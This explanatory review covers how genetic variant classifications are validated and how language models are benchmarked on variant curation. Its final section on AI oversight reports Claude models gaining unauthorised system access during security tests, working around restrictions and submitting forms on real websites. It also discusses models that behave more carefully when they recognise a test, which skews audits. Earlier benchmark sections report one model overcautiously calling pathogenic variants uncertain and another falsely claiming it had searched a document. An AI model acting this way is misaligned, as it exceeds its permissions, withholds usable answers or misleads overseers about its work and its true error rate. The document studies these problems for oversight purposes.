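- **The controls may be easier.** Zeiberg and colleagues warn that known pathogenic variants may damage genes more severely than those still to be classified. In their data, 19% of VUS had indeterminate assay scores, compared with 9% of the controls in the table above.
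- **The test isn't fully independent.** ClinVar's controls helped set the thresholds on which the workflow depends. For four genes, the team used labels from December 2018 to reduce the chance that laboratories had relied on the same assays. For the others they used labels from January 2025.
- **The hardest cases were removed.** Variants with conflicting assay results never entered the comparison.

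The study also includes a cleaner but much smaller test. The team took classifications by ClinGen's expert panels, removed all evidence from assays and predictors, and kept the variants that still had a definite category. Of the 179 variants that could be tested with REVEL, the workflow disagreed with the panels on four (2.23%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 5.6%. Before the final filters, the set contained 175 pathogenic variants and only 19 benign ones, so it is a poor test of how often the workflow calls benign variants pathogenic.

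Errors could go unnoticed among the VUS, as a rough calculation shows. If 10% of the 16,115 VUS are pathogenic, that is about 1,610 variants. The workflow called 951 variants pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Even if all those calls are right, about 660 pathogenic variants are left among the uncertain results and the 11,184 benign calls. If half of them are among the benign calls, about 3% of those calls are wrong.

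The 4.9% of benign reclassifications that rested only on a single point from one source are a particular concern. Tejura and colleagues calculate that an assay can qualify for this point even if it misses about 40% of pathogenic variants. If the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic is 10%, about 5% of the variants called likely benign on such evidence would be pathogenic. If the prior is 50%, as might apply to a patient whose symptoms closely match the gene, 32% would be. The team advises caution with these calls, although the points system allows them.

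The choice of predictor also affects the trade-off between resolving more variants and making more errors. Using AlphaMissense resolved 79% of VUS instead of 75%, but raised disagreement with ClinVar from 0.66% to 1.14%. *Systematic Evaluation*, a 2026 University of Washington thesis on the same work, reports an error rate below 1% "among benign and pathogenic controls", which is more precise than a general claim of accuracy.

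### A test against medical records

Tejura and colleagues also tested the evidence against data on people's health, so that they didn't have to rely on ClinVar's labels as the correct answers. They used data from All of Us, an American research project that links volunteers' DNA to their medical records and survey answers. About 400,000 participants had data suitable for the analysis.

The team looked for diseases that a single faulty copy of a gene can cause, that appear in the records, and that affected enough participants. Seventeen gene-disease pairs qualified. For each pair, the team compared people with and without the disease and calculated an odds ratio, which measures how much more common the disease was among carriers of a given group of variants. They adjusted for age, sex and genetic ancestry.

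Variants with pathogenic evidence from the assays were significantly associated with disease in 14 of the 17 pairs. When the team combined assay and predictor points, groups of variants with at least 1 point were associated with cancer in ten genes. Such groups were also associated with a heart-rhythm disorder, hearing loss and an inherited form of diabetes. The assays were therefore detecting effects relevant to disease in patients, and circular labels can't easily explain the result.

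The test is much less informative about individual variants. A group can be strongly associated with disease even if some of its members are harmless. Missed pathogenic variants are even harder to detect in a benign group. For example, people carrying *MSH2* variants that REVEL's gene-specific calibration marked as benign had an odds ratio for cancer of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.07). If 1% of those carriers had a misclassified variant that made cancer five times as likely, the odds ratio would rise by only about 0.04, which the test could easily miss. Common variants also dominate the average because they have more carriers, so a mistake about a variant found in one participant has almost no effect.

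### When the assay measures the wrong function

A protein can be present in normal amounts and still not work. Biar and colleagues therefore ran a second set of assays on 391 missense variants, measuring whether TSC2 still restrained the growth pathway it normally controls. They found 69 variants with abnormal activity. Of these, 31 had normal protein abundance, so VAMP-seq alone would have missed them. These 31 clustered in the protein's active site, where a change can disable the protein without making it unstable.

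A damaging laboratory result is more informative than a normal one because a variant needs to break only one essential function to cause disease, but a laboratory can't show that it is harmless without considering every relevant function. Calibration can reveal that an assay misses a relevant function if enough known pathogenic variants score as normal. For VAMP-seq data on *PTEN*, ExCALIBR gave no benign evidence because many pathogenic variants had the same scores as harmless ones.

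Variants in the same gene can cause different diseases by changing its activity in opposite directions. Calhoun, Dawood and colleagues (2025), in *Combining multiplexed functional data to improve variant classification*, give the example of *CARD11*, a gene active in immune cells. Variants that weaken it can cause immune deficiency, while variants that overactivate it can cause an excess of immune cells. One assay measured the two effects separately by growing some of the cells with a drug. Calhoun and colleagues advise against merging those results into one score, because how to interpret a variant depends on the patient's disease.

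The choice of cells matters too. Most multiplexed assays have used cancer cell lines, which may lack features of the tissue where a disease develops. *Editing stem cell genomes at scale to measure variant effects* describes an alternative in which researchers edited variants into stem cells and grew some of those cells into heart muscle cells before measuring the protein.

Even similar assays of the same gene can disagree. In January 2025, two teams published saturation genome editing results for the same part of *BRCA2*, one using human cells and the other mouse stem cells. Their results differed for 1,052 of 6,208 shared variants, or 16.9%. In *Clinical variant interpretation comparing two saturation genome editing-based functional studies for BRCA2*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for the variants in 24 years of records from a hospital in Seoul and found 88, of which 13 had conflicting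 results. The assays gave opposite results for eight of the 13, and one result was uncertain for each of the other five.

Each assay marked one known pathogenic variant as benign. The human-cell assay made two serious errors among the 13 variants and the mouse-cell assay made three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence was more useful when the two assays agreed, and 27 of 29 VUS moved to a definite category. Shin and colleagues recommend using no assay evidence for a variant when the results conflict. However, only 15 of the 40 genes in the IGVF collection had more than one dataset, so nobody could have seen such a conflict for the other 25.

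### Choosing fair controls

An assay can look better or worse depending on which controls researchers choose. CanVIG-UK, a network of British and Irish cancer genetics specialists, studied this by building sets of controls for five assays in 2,120 ways. *‘Truthsets’ for clinical validation of large-scale functional assays* (Allen, Rowlands and colleagues, 2026) gives the network's resulting advice.

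Their main recommendation is to test an assay only on missense variants if laboratories will mostly use it for those. Many developers also include nonsense and synonymous variants, which are much easier to tell apart. An assay could separate these two types perfectly and still confuse a mildly damaging missense variant with a harmless one. For many of the assays that CanVIG-UK examined, the easier controls raised the pathogenic evidence above 6 points, enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic without any other evidence.

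Restricting the controls to missense variants leaves fewer of them. *The Performance of In Silico Prediction Tools for Variant Curation* calculates that a test with 97% accuracy on both pathogenic and benign variants needs at least 30 pathogenic and 31 benign controls to support moderate evidence with statistical confidence. OddsPath requires far fewer controls, since a perfect assay reaches moderate evidence with only five benign ones.

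To find more controls, Allen and colleagues accept classifications with fewer ClinVar stars and some that differ only in confidence. They argue that wrong labels among the controls will make an assay look worse, so the resulting evidence will be too weak rather than too strong. That holds for random mistakes but not if the assay itself helped set the labels, so they also recommend excluding labels that may depend on it.

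They also allow "proxy" benign controls, which are variants that no laboratory has submitted as benign but that qualify on population frequency and predictor scores. This helps when a gene has almost no other benign controls, but it may select variants that are easy for predictors to recognise. If these variants are also easy for the assay to recognise, its evidence will look stronger than it is for difficult variants. Adding a predictor's points to the assay's points would then be less safe than the separate calibrations suggest.

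CanVIG-UK wants clinical laboratories to choose the controls before seeing how the assay performs on them, and to repeat the validation independently of the assay's developers. A developer who tries many sets of controls and reports only the one on which the assay performs best would overstate the evidence, even if every control were labeled correctly.

### Blind tests of predictors

Assays can also provide test answers that predictors' developers haven't seen. CAGI, the recurring prediction contest, uses unpublished assay results in some challenges, and independent assessors score the entries. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* covers 50 challenges from the first five editions. It found strong performance on clinically pathogenic variants, but less definite results for variants that affect gene regulation.

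Repeated measurements can show the best a predictor could do. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* compared predictions for 28 variants from lung tumours with unpublished laboratory results. The experimenters had measured the variants more than once, and the measurements didn't agree perfectly. REVEL's scores correlated with the results about as well as the repeated experiments correlated with each other, so a better match would have been hard to detect. However, 28 variants are too few to say how REVEL would do on other genes.

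Another challenge used 219 VUS in *ARSA*, a gene linked to a severe disease of the nervous system. Fifteen teams took part, and the best submission came from coding bootcamp participants who used standard machine-learning tools. *Evaluation of enzyme activity predictions for variants of unknown significance* reports that advanced deep-learning models improved on simpler methods by a small but statistically significant amount.

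The seventh CAGI, in December 2025, was much larger. *Toward Advanced Quantitative Prediction of Missense Variant Effects* lists four of its challenges, which had between 8,867 and 19,138 variants each. One used the 8,891 *TSC2* variants measured by Biar and colleagues, who posted their results a month later. The final rankings had not been published when the paper was written.

These contests prevent a predictor from training on the answers, but they test agreement with an assay. If VAMP-seq misses a variant that disables the active site, a predictor that correctly flags the variant loses points. The CAGI contest that Rastogi and colleagues assessed instead used later clinical classifications as the answers.

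Once an assay's results are public, developers can train predictors on them, as FuncVEP's developers did with earlier experiments. A laboratory that adds such a predictor's points to the assay's own may count the same experiment twice. Predictors trained on assays are most useful for genes that nobody has measured. Where an assay exists, laboratories need a predictor that wasn't trained on it, or a joint calibration of the predictor and the assay.

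### Whether assays and predictors are enough

The main argument for classifying variants on assays and predictors alone is that most VUS have little clinical evidence. Assays also work equally well for variants from populations that genetic research has neglected. In the Brotman Baty Institute's *Incredible Collaboration*, Lea Starita, a leader of the IGVF study, describes a goal of having assay data for at least 1,000 clinically relevant genes within five to ten years. Her colleague Doug Fowler says that extending the workflow to all such genes would make VUS "far less of a problem" without eliminating them.

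Draft version 4 would allow an assay to contribute up to 8 points in either direction, so a single assay could be enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic.

The argument for requiring clinical evidence is that a variant can damage a gene without causing disease. The IGVF workflow does not account for whether a disease requires one faulty copy of a gene or two, or whether it results from lost or excess function. Some people with a damaging variant never become ill. Allen and colleagues say that the field urgently needs guidance on variants found in healthy people when an assay is the only evidence. The prior probability that a variant is pathogenic is usually low in such people, so a larger share of the pathogenic calls would be false.

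Allen and colleagues consider a mistaken move from VUS to likely benign less harmful, because doctors shouldn't act on either result. But a benign label can end the search for more evidence, and 62 of the 67 known errors in the IGVF study were mistaken moves to likely benign. The low overall error rate is therefore a better argument for using assays widely than for dropping clinical evidence.

The evidence best supports relying on assays and predictors for benign calls when an assay covers the relevant functions and gives a strong result. A pathogenic call is more credible when the patient has the disease that the gene causes, because the illness raises the prior probability that the variant is pathogenic. For a healthy person, or for a benign call that rests on a single point, a family study or an independent assay could change the classification.

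## Tests of language models that classify variants

A predictor or an assay gives a laboratory one score per variant. A curator, the specialist who prepares a classification, does much more. The curator finds the papers that mention a variant, extracts the findings, gives each an evidence code (the rules' label for a criterion and its strength) and writes a rationale. Developers are now testing language models on all of these tasks. A mistake in any of them can change the variant's category, but some are much cheaper to check than others:

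| Task | How a person can check it | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant papers | Repeat the search independently | High, because a missed paper leaves no trace |
| Match the variant to the one in the paper | Look for it in the text and tables | Usually minutes, more if the paper uses old numbering |
| Extract the findings | Compare them with the original passage | Low if the AI cites the passage |
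| Choose the evidence code | Apply the gene's rules to the findings | High, because it takes a trained curator |
| Add up the points | Recalculate the total | Almost nothing |
| Write the rationale | Compare each statement with the paper | Moderate |

In *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 talk from Baylor College of Medicine, Murugan said that a hard variant takes about 80 minutes to interpret. A reviewer who repeated every step would therefore save little time by using AI.

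### Finding the papers and the variant

*Evidence Aggregator* (2025) describes a Microsoft language-model system that found 97% of the relevant papers and 92% of the variants in them, but was only about 80% accurate on details of patients and variants.

In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 1,058 abstracts. Half came from papers that ClinGen's curators had used for evidence from laboratory experiments. GPT-4o-mini recognised 90% of these and o4-mini 89%, but the models also flagged 35–41% of the other abstracts. Some of those may describe experiments on other variants, so the true false-positive rate could be lower.

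The next step is to find the variant in the paper, which may use a different name for it. Murugan gave five models 281 papers and asked whether each contained a particular variant. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right 97.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 94.3% and o4-mini 93.6%. However, 268 of the papers contained the variant, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 95.4% of the time, more often than Claude Sonnet 4 or o4-mini.

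False matches are the more dangerous mistakes because they attach one variant's evidence to another, but the 13 papers without the variant are too few to measure how often they occur. Claude Sonnet 4 reported a match in four of the 13. Three of the other models reported none, but their true rate of false matches could still be as high as 21%.

Saadat and Fellay let the models abstain if they could not confidently match the variant. Across 466 pairs of variants and papers, GPT-4o-mini found a match in 339 and o4-mini in 323, even though curators had cited each paper for the variant it was paired with.

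### Reading and weighing the evidence

Once o4-mini had matched a variant, it was good at judging whether the experiment showed damage. It gave a verdict for 92% of the matched pairs, and 96% of its verdicts agreed with the curators.

GPT-4o-mini's results show how an overall score can hide a serious weakness. Its F1 score was 0.96 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision (the share of "damaging" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of damaging results that the model finds). A program that answered "damaging" every time would have scored about 0.95. When curators had concluded that an experiment showed no damage, GPT-4o-mini agreed only 37% of the time, compared with 83% for o4-mini. The published rates imply that the test contained only about 30 to 35 such cases.

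Losses also build up from step to step. If o4-mini's rates are independent, the share of relevant papers that it would carry through to the right verdict is

0.885 × 0.693 × 0.916 × 0.963 ≈ 54%

The factors are the rates at which the system recognised the abstract, matched the variant, gave a verdict and got the verdict right. The 96% accuracy is only the last of these. The calculation leaves out papers that the initial search missed or the system could not download.

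Both models were much worse at judging the strength of the evidence, choosing the curators' tier only 34–36% of the time. Confusing supporting with strong evidence changes a variant's total by 3 points. *VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a very similar test. All four models still did poorly at judging strength. The strength often depends on how well the experimenters validated their method, which a paper may mention only in a table or supplement.

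*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested eight models on a wider range of evidence codes, using the detailed rules that ClinGen's panels write for each gene. In the first test, the models chose codes for 205 variant-paper pairs. GPT-4o identified the direction of the evidence with 86% precision, but no model exceeded 42% precision on the exact codes, a figure reached by o4-mini.

In the second test, the models received one criterion and decided whether the paper met it. Curators had accepted 43% of the criteria, but GPT-4o accepted 66%, including more than half of those the curators had rejected. Most of the other models also accepted too many. Accepting one unmet strong criterion adds 4 points, enough to move a variant from 2 points to likely pathogenic. *Benchmarking large language models GPT-4o, llama 3.1, and qwen 2.5* found that all three models also rated the evidence for variants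 in tumours too highly.

A model can also extract every fact correctly and still misapply a rule. Murugan describes a paper on *MUTYH*, a gene linked to a recessive form of bowel cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 14 patients with the variant, 13 of whom had only one copy. None of the 14 counted as evidence under the rules for this disease, so the model correctly reported zero. A model that found the same patients but ignored the rule would have reported 14.

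### Right answers with wrong explanations

Queen and colleagues also checked whether the models chose the right code for the right reason. When a model's code was correct, they compared its explanation with the curator's and counted a match if both referred to the same piece of evidence and drew the same conclusion from it. GPT-4o's explanations matched in 49% of these cases, and in 70% when the prompt included 30 examples of curators' work. With the examples, o4-mini's rate rose from 66% to 68%.

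These figures are uncertain because another language model made the comparisons, and it agreed only moderately with a manual review (F1 score of 0.74). A mismatch also doesn't prove an explanation is false, since a paper may support the same code in two ways. Part of GPT-4o's improvement may have come from imitating the curators' style. Still, Queen and colleagues report that models often invented or misread results when their codes were correct.

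If 42% of o4-mini's codes were right and 66% of those had a matching explanation, about 28% of its proposals were right on both. A wrong explanation behind a correct code does harm later, rather than immediately, when a laboratory reuses the recorded finding under new rules or combines it with other evidence. The finding may come from a different experiment, or the laboratory may already have counted it.

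A reviewer who reads only the explanation and not the paper can miss such errors because a false explanation may look thorough. One of Murugan's papers, from 1998, lists a variant in the cholesterol gene *LDLR* as D461H. The variant is now called Asp482His because modern numbering includes 21 amino acids that the cell cuts off to make the finished protein. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the conversion and found the variant. Claude Sonnet 4 listed D461H among the names to look for, reported that it had searched the whole document for all of them, and wrongly concluded that the variant was absent.

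Models can also cite the relevant evidence and still choose the wrong category. In *VariantBench*, Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues (2025) gave three models population frequencies and predictor scores for 100 variants, 20 from each of the five categories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the relevant numbers in more than 95% of their explanations. Gemini, the most accurate of the three, chose the right category only about half of the time. Claude 3 Opus was right 21% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

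Most of the mistakes in this test were overcautious, unlike those in the tests by Queen and colleagues. Claude 3 Opus called almost 90% of the pathogenic variants uncertain, even when the prompt included the decisive evidence. Because the direction of a model's errors can depend on the task, a laboratory can't assume that a model that is cautious here will stay cautious when it reads full papers.

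The reference answers in VariantBench also have problems, because they come from a fixed program instead of experts. The program counts a REVEL score above 0.5 as supporting evidence, but scores from 0.5 to 0.643 count as no evidence on ClinGen's calibrated scale. As Basharat and colleagues describe the rules, strong evidence makes a variant pathogenic, but strong, moderate and supporting evidence together make it only likely pathogenic. The prompts also left out the program's cut-offs for population frequency. A model that followed ClinGen's guidance would have lost marks.

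### How serious the errors are

The final category is easy to score, but a single accuracy figure treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose an AI system classifies 1,000 variants whose correct categories are known:

| Correct category | Called pathogenic | Called uncertain | Called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic (50) | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| Uncertain (700) | 15 | 675 | 10 |
| Benign (250) | 0 | 10 | 240 |

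The system is right about 950 variants, or 95%. But it calls 10 of the 50 pathogenic variants benign, so one in five patients with a harmful variant would get false reassurance. If the laboratory reviewed all 50 pathogenic calls, it would correct 15 errors and raise the accuracy to 96.5%, but it would still miss all 10 of these variants. Another system could be 95% accurate but call the 10 variants uncertain, which would leave them open to later review.

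AIVA, a system that runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did well on this most serious error. Its developers compared it with ClinGen's expert panels on 8,387 variants, giving it the gene, the disease and the pattern of inheritance. With the "likely" grades merged into the definite ones, the results were:

| Panel's category | AIVA: pathogenic | AIVA: uncertain | AIVA: benign |
|---|---|---|---|
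| Pathogenic (3,518) | 3,113 | 404 | 1 |
| Uncertain (2,851) | 464 | 2,250 | 137 |
| Benign (2,018) | 18 | 540 | 1,460 |

AIVA agreed with the panels on 81% of the variants. Of its 1,564 errors, 99% were shifts to an adjacent category. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because VUS is adjacent to both other categories, so every error involving VUS counts as an adjacent shift.

Many of these shifts would matter to a patient. AIVA called 464 uncertain variants pathogenic, which could lead to treatment that the evidence doesn't justify. It also called 404 pathogenic variants uncertain, which could leave a patient without a diagnosis. In all, the panels disagreed with 13% of AIVA's pathogenic calls.

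The share of unsupported pathogenic calls would be much higher in routine testing, because uncertain variants are more common there than in this test, where they made up only 34%. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 variants, of which 900 are uncertain, 50 pathogenic and 50 benign. At the same error rates, AIVA would call about 191 of them pathogenic, and the panels would agree with only 44 of those calls.

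Some of the 464 upgrades may be right, since a panel's classification can predate the latest evidence. Only a new review of those variants could show how many are.

AIVA did better on average than two programs that apply the rules automatically. Its F1 score, averaged over the three categories, was 80.5%, compared with 75.3% for BIAS-2015 and 60.6% for InterVar. But BIAS-2015 did better for eight of the 35 panels. For the cancer gene *TP53*, it scored 59.4% and AIVA scored 48.0%. İnan, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *AAVC*, report 94% agreement with expert classifications for a newer automated program. AIVA's developers did not test against that program, so it is unclear whether a language model improves on the best of these programs.

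Smaller tests provide little evidence about rare, serious errors. *DeepSeek as the paradigm shift in rare disease diagnosis* reports that a system using DeepSeek-R1 matched human curators on 150 ClinGen variants. Even if the system had made no serious errors in those 150 cases, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 2%.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

ClinGen publishes its panels' classifications with their reasoning, so a language model may have been trained on the answers. This form of circularity is harder to remove than the circularity in calibrating predictors, because companies rarely publish their large language models' training data. Shah and colleagues found that AI web crawlers, programs that collect online material for AI systems, account for about 2.4% of requests to ClinGen's data service, but this does not show which models were trained on the data.

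As with predictors, testers can use only answers published after a model's training data ends. Murugan gives this date as June 2024 for o4-mini. In a separate test, Queen and colleagues had models extract experimental evidence linking genes to diseases, using only ClinGen entries made after 7 July 2024. Unless the same answers had appeared elsewhere earlier, o4-mini can't have learned them in training. It found 84% of the kinds of evidence that the curators had recorded, but proposed an average of 3.4 pieces of evidence per paper, compared with the curators' 1.3.

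VariantBench indirectly tests whether models remember ClinVar entries. One criterion depends on whether ClinVar lists another variant with the same amino acid change as pathogenic. All three models almost never applied this criterion correctly without being given that information, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash applied it almost perfectly when the prompt included it. These two models apparently could not reliably recall individual ClinVar entries, though newer or larger models might.

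A system that searches the internet can find the answer during the test, even if its training data didn't contain it. According to mamidihealth's *Benchmarking AIVA (Part 2)*, AIVA queries databases and scientific literature as it works. If AIVA can reach the panel's entry in ClinVar or ClinGen, it can copy the classification. Rerunning the test with those sites blocked would measure how much of the 81% agreement depends on them.

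A model can also pick up the answer from the text it is given. ClinVar-BERT, a small language model, reads the summaries that laboratories attach to their ClinVar submissions and looks for VUS that may deserve another review. *From Text to Translation*, a December 2024 preprint by Li, Li and colleagues, reports 97% accuracy on summaries not used in training. But the test summaries could still contain sentences stating the laboratory's conclusion. The researchers had removed such sentences from the training data because earlier versions of the model had often learned laboratories' standard phrasing instead of the evidence.

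ClinVar-BERT did much worse when the researchers checked it against laboratory measurements from five genes. It chose the correct category out of three (damaging, intermediate or preserved function) only 48% of the time. It separated damaging variants from those with preserved function well (AUROC 0.93), but it barely separated preserved from intermediate function (AUROC 0.55, close to guessing). The model is therefore better suited to ranking variants for review than to classifying them. BWH Genetics' *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (2026) reports that the final paper appeared in *Genome Medicine* in May 2026 and describes its purpose as helping experts decide what to re-review.

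### What newer models may change

By December 2026, newer models had superseded all the general-purpose ones in these tests:

| Test | Models | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Queen and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B | ClinGen curators |
| Basharat and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash | A fixed program |
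| Saadat and Fellay | GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini | ClinGen curators' comments, sorted by GPT-4.1-mini |
| Murugan | GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Expert curators |
| mamidihealth | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | ClinGen panels |

The scores probably understate what current models can do, but progress may differ between tasks. In Murugan's test, the three larger models were clearly better at recognising old variant names. In Saadat and Fellay's test, o4-mini was far better than GPT-4o-mini at recognising harmless results, but no better at judging evidence strength.

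A new model can also make different mistakes from the old one, so a laboratory can't rely on the error rates it measured before an upgrade. Even the same model can answer differently when asked twice. Murugan's team tested this by running models ten times on each of 20 papers, half simple and half complex.

### Experts working with these tools

Most of these tests compare an AI system's answers with recorded ones. In practice, an expert reviews the output, so the result depends on both the system and the expert. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study in which experts re-examined 376 unsolved cases with one of the company's reasoning models. The model's leads contributed to 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. Nobody had published the answers to these cases, so the model could not have memorised them. To judge how much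 time such a tool saves, a clinic would also need to know how many false leads the experts had to reject.

In *AIVARI Agent*, Kang, Kim and colleagues tested a system that decides which of a patient's variants to report. In 300 clinical cases, it had a sensitivity of 90.5%, but only 35% of the entries it proposed were correct, so an expert reviewing its list would reject about two entries for each one kept.

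AI can also check work that people have already done. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* tests models on claims from CIViC, a public database of variants in cancer. Reviewers who read only the entries that the AI flagged could catch more than half of the errors while reading less than 20% of the content. But up to half of the errors would remain in the entries they didn't read.

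Experts may also defer to the AI, accepting an answer they would have rejected working alone. The benchmarks can't measure this because no expert sees the AI's answer before deciding. To see how large the effect could be, suppose an AI makes 1,000 pathogenic calls, of which 134 are wrong, as in AIVA's test. A reviewer who checks every call and catches 80% of the errors will catch 107 and miss 27. An equally skilled reviewer who accepts half of the calls without checking will catch about 54 and miss 80.

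The second reviewer agrees with the AI 95% of the time and the first only 89%. A laboratory that judged the AI by agreement would therefore think the AI was more accurate when the reviewers were less careful. To tell the two situations apart, the laboratory can insert cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also ask reviewers to classify some variants before they see the AI's answer. The second method takes as long as a full manual review, so it is practical only for a sample.

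Developers can make deference less damaging by giving the language model a smaller role. In *OtoVCE*, a system for inherited hearing loss, the model only extracts evidence from papers, and a conventional program applies the classification rules. Adding the model's evidence raised the system's sensitivity by 5.5 percentage points. A reviewer can compare each extracted finding with its source and doesn't have to check the arithmetic. The system can still miss papers, and a misread finding will still earn points unless the reviewer checks it against the paper.

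## How far the methods carry over to other AI systems

Language models that review code, search for security flaws or carry out tasks on websites also make more judgments than people can check. The methods that geneticists use for variants can help with these systems, but they depend on five conditions:

1. The checked cases resemble the unchecked ones.
2. The AI system behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check it.
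3. Some evidence comes from a source other than the AI system.
4. The truth tends to come out later, so people can find and correct old mistakes.
5. "Uncertain" is an allowed answer.

Variant predictors meet the second condition fully, and the classification rules provide for the fifth. Genetics only partly meets the other three. Other uses of AI can fail any of the five.

### Do the checked cases resemble the rest?

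Geneticists can sort variants by gene, protein domain and type of change, and see which groups lack control variants. No similar catalogue exists for the tasks people give a general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these models' capabilities as "jagged", because they do well on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks. They also do worse in languages less common in their training data. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that solves a hard problem can also solve an easy one, and have to test both.

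Project Glasswing shows how far a success rate can shift between groups of cases. In this project, Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, a success rate of 94.2%.

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had much less success with the reports he received. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer had analysed 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. At a success rate of 94.2%, he would have rejected only about two. Six others were real vulnerabilities of low severity, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists the remaining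 nine as awaiting assessment.

Several differences could explain the gap:

- **Selection:** Anthropic gives priority to flaws of critical and high severity when it sends cases for review, so the 6,376 are not a random sample.
- **Prior review:** VulnCheck, a security company, traces the curl reports to a newer Anthropic service that sends reports to maintainers before any person has reviewed them.
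- **Definition of the truth:** The security firms count a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer may apply a stricter standard.

Curl is also only one project, and VulnCheck may have picked it because the result was so poor. So the curl reports can't provide a success rate for the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed, and the 94.2% figure can't either.

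### When a model can recognise a test

A variant predictor gives a variant the same score whether or not an expert will check it. Google DeepMind also computed all the predictions in the AlphaGenome Atlas before anyone decided which ones to check. A language model's output, by contrast, can depend on anything in its input, which may include signs that the task is a test.

If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, random sampling no longer works, because the checked outputs differ from the rest however the auditor chose them. Suppose a model makes errors in a share p of its ordinary work, recognises a share q of the checks and makes no errors in those. The auditor will then measure an error rate of

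(1 − q) × p

and the rule of three's limit after n clean checks rises from 3/n to

3 / ((1 − q) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of the checks, 300 clean results show only that the error rate in ordinary work is at most 10%, not 1%. If it recognises all of them, clean results show nothing about ordinary work, however many there are. An auditor usually doesn't know what share of the checks the model recognises, and can't infer it from the clean results, because they look the same in each case.

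The auditor can avoid this problem by sampling from real work after the model has finished it, because the model can't react to a choice that nobody has made yet. This method requires complete records of what the model did, and it comes too late to prevent harm from the sampled actions. It is also impossible before a model's release, when developers most want to know how the model will behave.

Models can also be wrong about whether a setting is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The incidents show why testers need to record what a model has been told about its situation,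 because behaviour in a supposed simulation may not predict behaviour elsewhere. They don't prove, however, that the models would have acted differently if they had known the setting was real.

### Evidence from outside the system

Laboratory assays are valuable in genetics because a cell's response doesn't depend on any predictor. Running the code provides a similar check in software. For many other tasks, the easiest check is comparison with another language model, which may have learned from much of the same text.

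As with human checkers, extra AI judges help only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 5.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared groups of human judges with panels of three to seven language models. The judges read a debate about a scientific or technical claim and then chose between two statements. Under a confidence-weighted vote, the human groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the methods for combining the language models' answers improved accuracy significantly, even on larger panels. One plausible reason is that the models make the same mistakes.

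Discussion among the models sometimes made their judgments worse. In panels of similar models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In panels of different models, the opposite was true.

### Whether the truth comes out later

In genetics, laboratories learn slowly and unevenly whether a classification was right. In the largest cohorts, they reclassified only about 7–8% of unique uncertain variants. Reports of software flaws get more feedback, because a maintainer can reject a report, merge it with an earlier one or release a fix, and attackers may exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed. By November 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn 419 of the findings in its public ledger, much as a laboratory corrects its old classifications.

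Feedback can also be misleading. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. The other 440 could still have been dangerous, because they may have been fixed before attackers could use them.

In many other tasks, nobody learns whether the AI was right. If a model gives a manager poor advice and the project fails, the cause could be the advice, the market or bad luck. Auditors can't count on later corrections to reveal the model's error rate, so they have to thoroughly check a sample of its advice.

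### Room for "uncertain"

A laboratory can classify a variant as being of uncertain significance (VUS), but many tests of AI oversight require judges to choose an answer. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges had to pick one of two statements, though they also rated their confidence. Highly confident judgments after the debate were more reliable, so an overseer could accept those and send the rest to an expert.

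For an AI system that acts, abstaining means stopping to ask. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude instead submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude got around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. A points scheme for a system that acts would need an "uncertain" range in which the system must stop, and the surrounding software would have to enforce the stop.

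### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

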